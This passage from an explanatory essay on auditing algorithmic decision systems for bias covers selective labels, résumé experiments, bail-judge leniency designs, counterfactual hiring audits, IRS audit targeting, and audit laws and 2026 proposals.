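The range of possible results is often too wide to support a decision. The recorded AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 for both groups, but with α at 0.12 the true figure for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, which is close to chance, to 0.84. These extremes occur only if the hidden reoffenders all had the lowest scores among people who were not rearrested, or all had the highest. In simulations by Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, hidden cases usually had a mixture of scores, so the bounds are probably too wide. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) found something similar when it calculated fairness metrics from incomplete data. Its ranges always contained the true value but also included many unrealistic possibilities, and outside information could have narrowed them.

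An auditor cannot estimate α from the audited data without further assumptions. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tried to estimate the share of white reoffenders missing from the COMPAS records. With one type of model, their estimate was 13% assuming that some defendants were certain to reoffend, and 55% assuming that the recorded inputs determined exactly who would reoffend. The share needed to equalise the two groups' reoffending rates, almost a quarter, lies between these estimates.

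An auditor can report the smallest α that would change the conclusion instead of choosing a single value. Others can then compare that threshold with outside evidence, such as victim surveys or studies in which people report their own offences. This evidence may come from a different population. The best-known American self-report studies, for instance, followed teenagers in a few places and may be a poor guide to older defendants elsewhere.

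The hospital is in a better position because it can examine patients. Suppose it assesses a random sample of 50 group 1 patients who had a negative label and no place in the programme, and finds that 33 need care. That implies that about 36% of the group need care but were missed by both the label and the model. The true false negative rate is then between 54% and 58%, depending on how many patients with a negative label who did get a place also need care. Allowing for the small sample widens the range to about 49–61%, which still rules out the recorded 20%.

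## Causal analysis in audits of deployed systems

The hospital could settle much of the doubt about its records by examining 50 patients. Auditors of other systems can also look for new evidence instead of relying on the system's existing data. Some submit invented applications, while others compare decision-makers who received similar cases by chance or find a better record of the outcome. Each approach replaces some assumptions with evidence but can still miss certain kinds of bias.

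### Fictitious applicants

In the best-known experiment with invented applications, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) tested employers rather than software. They answered newspaper job ads with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a Black-sounding or white-sounding name. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* reanalyses their 4,870 applications. Employers offered an interview to 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.7).

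Because the names were assigned at random, the rest of the résumé cannot explain the gap, apart from chance differences. The researchers did not need a causal graph of applicants' lives to tell whether employers responded to the name. But they had to assume that a name changes only the race an employer perceives. If some names also suggest a social class, the experiment measures the response to both race and class.

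This design cannot detect a requirement that is itself unfair. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) describes the case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1965 the company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion. It applied the rule equally to everyone, but the rule excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The US Supreme Court found it illegal in 1971. An experimenter who sent the company pairs of applicants with the same education would have found nothing wrong. Such experiments are also impossible where the decision-maker meets the person, as at a bail hearing.

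Researchers can sometimes hide race instead of changing it. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) describes a field trial that masked people's race in the police narratives prosecutors used for real charging decisions. Such a trial can show whether prosecutors respond to the stated race, but not whether the officer described the incident fairly, because the rest of the narrative stays the same.

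### Callbacks as a flawed record of what applicants deserve

The résumé experiment measures a gap between groups, but it does not show whether employers turned away deserving Black applicants or favoured undeserving white ones. *Identifying the desert decision rule* tries to separate the two by treating a callback, Y, as a flawed record of the decision the applicant deserved, Y*. It makes three main assumptions:

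- People with the same résumé are equally likely to deserve a callback, whatever their race.
- Employers never call back undeserving Black applicants or turn away deserving white ones.
- Some recorded variable helps to predict who deserves a callback but does not affect how employers discriminate. Here it is the quality of the résumé, which the experimenters had set as high or low.

An invented example shows how these assumptions reveal the deserved decisions. Suppose the callback rates are

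| | Low-quality résumé | High-quality résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Black-sounding name | 7% | 14% |
| White-sounding name | 14.5% | 24% |

Discrimination reduces both rates in the first row by the same proportion, so it does not change their ratio. High-quality applicants must therefore be twice as likely as low-quality ones to deserve a callback. Favouritism likewise reduces both rejection rates for white applicants by the same proportion. Those rates are 85.5% and 76%, so low-quality applicants must be 1.125 times as likely as high-quality ones not to deserve a callback. Both conditions hold only if 10% of low-quality applicants and 20% of high-quality applicants deserve a callback. Employers therefore turned away 30% of deserving Black applicants and called back 5% of undeserving white ones.

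In the real data, the method estimates that 1.6% of decisions differed from the deserved one. An auditor could have calculated this figure without the full model. Because half the applicants had each kind of name, the first two assumptions imply that the share of wrong decisions is half the callback gap. The full model adds information about where the errors were. It found little favouritism towards white applicants. For a cluster of roughly 100 to 200 applicants, almost all seeking jobs as sales representatives, it estimated a chance of about 60% that an employer would turn away a deserving Black applicant.

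The breakdown depends on the third assumption. If employers skimmed Black applicants' résumés and missed the extra qualifications on stronger ones, discrimination would vary with quality and the ratios would be misleading. The paper reports that its results hold under mild or moderate violations of the assumptions but not severe ones. In simulations where employers broke the second assumption 10% of the time, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only about 84% of runs. With real applicants, the method would also assume that each résumé accurately showed what the person deserved, so it would not detect whether a qualification was recorded less accurately for one group.

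### Testing a hiring model one decision at a time

Software makes such experiments cheap, because an auditor can submit the same file as often as necessary. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a test for systems that screen job applicants. The auditor first divides the inputs into legitimate qualifications and protected attributes, grouping close proxies with the latter. For each applicant, the auditor then changes the protected attributes and proxies to the values of the advantaged group and runs the file again:

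shift = original score − score after the change

The audit flags a decision if the change moves the score across the pass mark. One applicant in the study failed with a score of 28.1 but passed with 66.3 after the change.

The audit also breaks down the shift, and for this applicant it attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to 21.5 points, just over half of the actual shift of 38, because the breakdown comes from a simpler linear model fitted to the scores. An applicant contesting the decision could rely more on the total shift than on the breakdown.

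Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so the study used models trained for the purpose on the Adult income and COMPAS datasets. In the Adult test, an income above $50,000 counted as a pass. The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions. Rejections that became passes were 0.9% of all decisions. The other 7.1% must have been passes that became rejections, so an employer that reversed every flagged decision would mostly be withdrawing offers.

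The study also ranks decisions for human review by the size of the shift. Reviewing the top 5% would find 55% of the applicants whose rejection the change reversed, compared with 6% if reviewers chose people by group. But the study defines a biased decision as one that the change reverses, so these figures do not show that other evidence would confirm the discrimination the test identifies. An auditor who has run the test can also list every reversed rejection without the ranking.

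The comparison revealed a mistake that auditors could easily make. An earlier version of the method measured the share of a score's explanation that came from protected inputs. Ranking decisions by that share identified the reversed ones worse than chance (AUC 0.265), because it did not account for how close each applicant was to the pass mark.

Reversing all the flagged decisions raised the ratio of women's pass rate to men's from 0.08 to 0.45. Much of the remaining gap came through education and working hours, which the auditor had classed as qualifications. Barach describes the method as "model based, not causal", since it measures how much the model relies on the proxies the auditor lists and does not identify causes in the world. If a biased outcome label had led the model to give education too much weight, the test would not detect it.

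### Outcomes known only for some people

None of these experiments shows whether people who would have the same outcome get the same decision. An auditor would need to know the outcomes to find out, but the decision often determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. A court learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It differs from measurement bias because outcomes are missing rather than wrong, although the recorded outcomes may also be wrong.

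Arnold and colleagues found a way to estimate the missing rates for bail decisions in New York City. They wanted to compare the release rates of white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They defined misconduct as missing a court appearance or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. The city's courts assign judges to shifts by rota, so defendants arrested at the same time and place face a more lenient or a stricter judge almost at random.

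Lenient judges reveal more of the outcomes. Suppose judges who release 84% of white defendants find that 25% of the people they release commit misconduct, while judges who release 92% find that 27.5% do. A straight line through these points reaches 30% at a release rate of 100%. That is an estimate of how many white defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Suppose the same calculation gives 40% for Black defendants. The auditor can then work out how any one judge treats people with the same outcome:

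| One judge's cases | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 300 | 400 |
| Released | 840 | 750 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 210 | 240 |
| Release rate, among those who would commit misconduct | 70% | 60% |
| Release rate, among everyone else | 90% | 85% |

The judge releases white defendants 9 percentage points more often. The gap is 10 points among defendants who would commit misconduct and 5 points among the rest. Overall, 35% of defendants would commit misconduct, so the weighted average gap is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 5 = 6.75 points. The other 2.25 points reflect the difference in misconduct rates between the groups.

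The study covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Within the same courtroom and period, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They estimated that 87% of judges contributed to this remaining disparity. They also simulated quotas for each judge's release rates by race. Quotas based on their estimates would have almost eliminated the disparity, while quotas based on the raw gaps would have put white defendants at a slight disadvantage.

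The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, and that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. The study's main finding held with both straight and curved lines. Defendants' characteristics hardly predicted how lenient their judge was, which gives some support to the claim that judges were assigned almost at random.

But the method assumes that recorded misconduct is accurate. If heavier policing leads to more rearrests of Black defendants, the calculation will attribute part of the release gap to real risk. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an estimate of zero would not rule out discrimination in bail decisions that originates elsewhere. They report that the finding also holds for other definitions of misconduct. New York law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court, which depends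 less on how police patrol.

### From judges to algorithms

An algorithm's recommendations present the same difficulty, because the auditor still cannot see how detained defendants would have behaved. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) extended their method to this case in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They again extrapolated from the more lenient judges to estimate each group's rate of misconduct, and also the number of people whom the algorithm would recommend for release and who would then commit misconduct.

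They trained a machine learning model on the New York data without race, ethnicity or gender, and set it to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, and 7.9 points of this gap remained among people with the same potential for misconduct. Their estimates imply that it would have released 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black defendants who would do so. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was statistically significant only when the algorithm released relatively few people. A test of equal opportunity limited to those defendants could therefore have missed the disparity.

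A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment tool, gave a similar result, with 6.7 of 9.1 points remaining. Courts were not using either model, so the study shows how an auditor could examine a deployed algorithm but does not examine one.

Correcting for the missing outcomes made little difference in this case, as the gap calculated from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower. The difference would not be this small everywhere, because judges in New York released nearly three quarters of defendants, and a system that approved few people would leave more outcomes unknown.

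A company that runs its own experiments can avoid extrapolation. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, propose making decisions at random, such as who gets an advertisement or a discount, and recording the outcomes for people who do and don't get it. The auditor can then estimate how each group would fare under any rule for choosing recipients, without a full causal graph. Where random decisions would be too dangerous, as in medicine, they suggest switching at random between two algorithms that experts have already approved.

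Enouen and colleagues judge a system against what would have happened without it. For a college, their "no-worse-off" measure compares how many people in each group graduate under its admissions policy with how many would have graduated if the college did not exist. This isolates the college's effect but accepts existing inequality as the starting point. Random assignment in the experiment also cannot correct graduation records that are less accurate for one group.

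### How a control variable can hide discrimination

Many audits adjust for every recorded variable before comparing groups, which can hide discrimination if one of them is a proxy. Suppose white and Black defendants are equally likely to commit misconduct, but 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants have a previous arrest because police patrol their neighbourhoods differently. A judge releases 90% of people without a previous arrest and 60% of people with one, whatever their race. Overall, the judge releases 84% of white defendants and 78% of Black defendants, but there is no gap after adjusting for previous arrests.

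An auditor who compares only people with the same arrest record will find no gap, because the adjustment hides a 6-point disparity. That disparity is the effect of an arrest record on release (30 points) multiplied by the difference between the groups in how common such records are (20%). Arnold and colleagues call the bias from such adjustments included-variable bias. In New York, their estimate of the disparity fell from 4.2 points to 3.5 when they adjusted for criminal history and type of charge.

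With no controls, the gap would include any real difference in misconduct, so Arnold and colleagues adjust for misconduct itself rather than for the information the judge used to predict it.

Whether the adjusted figure is a mistake depends on the auditor's question. In American law, disparate treatment requires evidence of intent, and on one view the right comparison is between people who are identical in every recorded respect except race. Fictitious applicants provide that comparison. It is the wrong comparison for disparate impact, because an auditor who held every input equal would miss cases like the one at Duke Power.

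Studying only people who have reached a certain stage can cause a related error. Suppose police arrest white people only on strong evidence but arrest Black people on weak evidence too. A fair prosecutor would then charge a smaller share of the Black people arrested. Equal charging rates would look fair, but some Black people would face charges on evidence too weak to justify them. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* discusses an argument of this kind by Knox and colleagues, who warn that arrest may itself result from discrimination.

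The paper considers what researchers can still learn about prosecutors if arrests were biased in ways the files do not show. In its main example, prosecutors see only the incident report. An auditor with the same reports could compare cases with similar reports to find out whether prosecutors added discrimination of their own. The comparison would not show whether the arrests or the reports were fair.

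### Changing the target of tax audits

An auditor's most useful step is sometimes to question what the system tries to predict. Elzayn and colleagues' study of American tax audits is an example. The study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers several times as often as others, even though it selects returns without considering race.

Much of the attention has focused on claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low incomes. Black taxpayers make 21% of these claims but receive 43% of the audits of claimants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. This implies that Black claimants are audited at about 2.8 times the rate of other claimants. Everyone in this comparison claims the credit, so a focus on auditing claimants cannot by itself explain the difference.

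Elzayn and colleagues trace the disparity among claimants largely to the IRS's policy of prioritizing people who had overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even if they exceed the tax a person owes. Suppose one claimant receives $2,000 too much because a child does not qualify, and another correctly claims the credit but hides business income worth $10,000 in tax. A system that looks for overclaimed credits will select the first claimant for audit, while one that looks for total unpaid tax will select the second.

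The study estimates what would happen if the IRS targeted total underreported tax while auditing the same number of people who claim the credit. A smaller share of the people audited would be Black, and the audits would uncover more noncompliance. More audits would examine business income and deductions, fewer would check whether a child qualified, and each audit would cost more.

As in the health-cost audit, changing the target changed which people the system selected. But the IRS could measure overclaimed credits perfectly and still have the same disparity, so the dispute is mainly about which kinds of noncompliance it should pursue. Audits cost less under the old target, but the new one finds more unpaid tax.

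To compare the two targets, a tax authority needs to know about errors on returns that its algorithm would not have chosen, which is the selective labels problem again. Auditing some returns at random solves this problem because every type of taxpayer then has a chance of selection. But even a random audit records only the underpayment that the examiner finds, so it will understate unpaid tax most in groups whose income is easiest to hide.

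### What audit rules require

Laws on algorithmic audits generally require less than these studies provide. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and a summary of the audit is public. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as one of several that require an audit but give little guidance on how to judge the evidence.

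The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios, as Barach notes. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. The four-fifths rule, a traditional American guideline, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The ratio in the résumé experiment was 6.45/9.65 = 0.67, below the threshold. New York's bail judges, whom the hiring law does not cover, released 69.5% of Black defendants and 76.7% of white defendants. Their ratio of 0.91 would have passed the four-fifths rule, although most of the gap in release rates remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

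Impact ratios measure demographic parity, so they can miss a biased outcome label. The hospital's first model would have had a perfect ratio of 1.

A group's ratio is also of limited use to a person challenging a rejection. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action over age discrimination in algorithmic screening. Barach argues that applicants in such disputes and the people reviewing their cases need evidence about individual decisions.

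The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing measurement bias. It requires providers of high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness, to look for biases in their data and to prevent or reduce them. A provider could meet this duty by checking whether an outcome label is less accurate for one group. But the Act does not specify a method, and Ceccon and colleagues point out that providers do not know which biases matter most or what evidence would be enough.

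This uncertainty could lead providers to check only how many people from each group are in the training data, which is simple to count and which both legislation and research have emphasised. A provider that balanced its groups without examining the labels could miss the more serious problem. In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, label errors combined with strong proxies did more damage than unbalanced groups.

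### Causal evidence in the 2026 proposals

Several papers from 2026 propose stricter standards of evidence for audits. Their authors tested these standards on simulated data or on models built for research, not on deployed systems.

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose requiring an institution to publish its causal graph before using a model. The graph would mark each path from the protected attribute as acceptable or unacceptable. The institution would then report a "causal harm rate", the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the unacceptable paths only. A digitally signed record would tie each decision to the published graph, so a lender accused of discrimination could not later redraw the graph to suit its defence.

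They tested this on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. When sex affected loan outcomes only through debt and credit score, which the graph marked as acceptable, the harm rate was zero. When they added a direct penalty for women, the harm rate rose to 0.43. The demographic parity gap was 0.29 in the second case, but it was also nonzero in the first.

The result depended on the graph. When the researchers removed the arrow for direct discrimination, the harm rate fell from 0.43 to 0.012, below their limit of 0.05, although the model and the data were the same. A lender that left out the arrow, by mistake or on purpose, would have a tamper-proof record of a false result. Adding an unnecessary arrow made little difference, so a regulator could reasonably require every graph to include the arrow for direct discrimination.

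Other parts of the test are harder to interpret. One simulation penalised applicants over 55 to illustrate proxy discrimination, and the harm rate was 0.39. But the simulation generated age independently of sex, so it is unclear which path from sex this figure measures. In a real dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, the harm rate was 0.20 and the demographic parity gap was 0.09. That analysis assumed that sex had a direct effect, so it cannot be evidence that the lenders discriminated.

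Jafta and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of the same pass mark everywhere. Their protocol is for decisions such as lending, where outcomes vary between neighbourhoods for both fair and unfair reasons. The auditor compares people with similar qualifications who live in places where the protected group makes up different shares of the population. Before looking at the outcomes, a regulator must declare which qualifications count and how much outcomes could vary between places under a fair system. The auditor then simulates a fair system in the same city many times, and flags the real system only if its disparity is unusually large compared with those in the simulations.

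In simulated cities, an audit using a pass mark taken from another population flagged up to 21% of fair systems, when the intended rate was 5%. Setting the mark separately for each city reduced this to 3.4% to 6.2%, but the audit then detected only 22% of unfair systems, down from 27%, so a pass would be weak evidence of fairness. The audit also needs accurate records of people's qualifications. It removes the part of each record that location explains, but an error that affects one group wherever its members live would remain.

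Auditors also need access to the system, which a buyer often cannot give them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that colleges buy to identify students at risk of dropping out. Vendors generally supply scores but forbid customers to inspect or alter the model, and the contracts prevent colleges from checking whether it discriminates through proxies. A test like Barach's would require the vendor to let an auditor submit altered files.

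McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 real student records from a public college in Ontario, but built their own model and simulated the restrictions of a vendor's contract. They tried six ways of making the results fairer without changing the model. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

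The choice of outcome caused a further problem that none of the six could correct. An adviser wants to know which students need help, but the software predicts which ones will finish their courses. International students at the college had usually finished in the past, so they received the highest predicted success rates. An international student who was struggling might therefore never appear on an adviser's list. To find such students, the college would need a record of who needed help, and the vendor would have to agree to predict that outcome.
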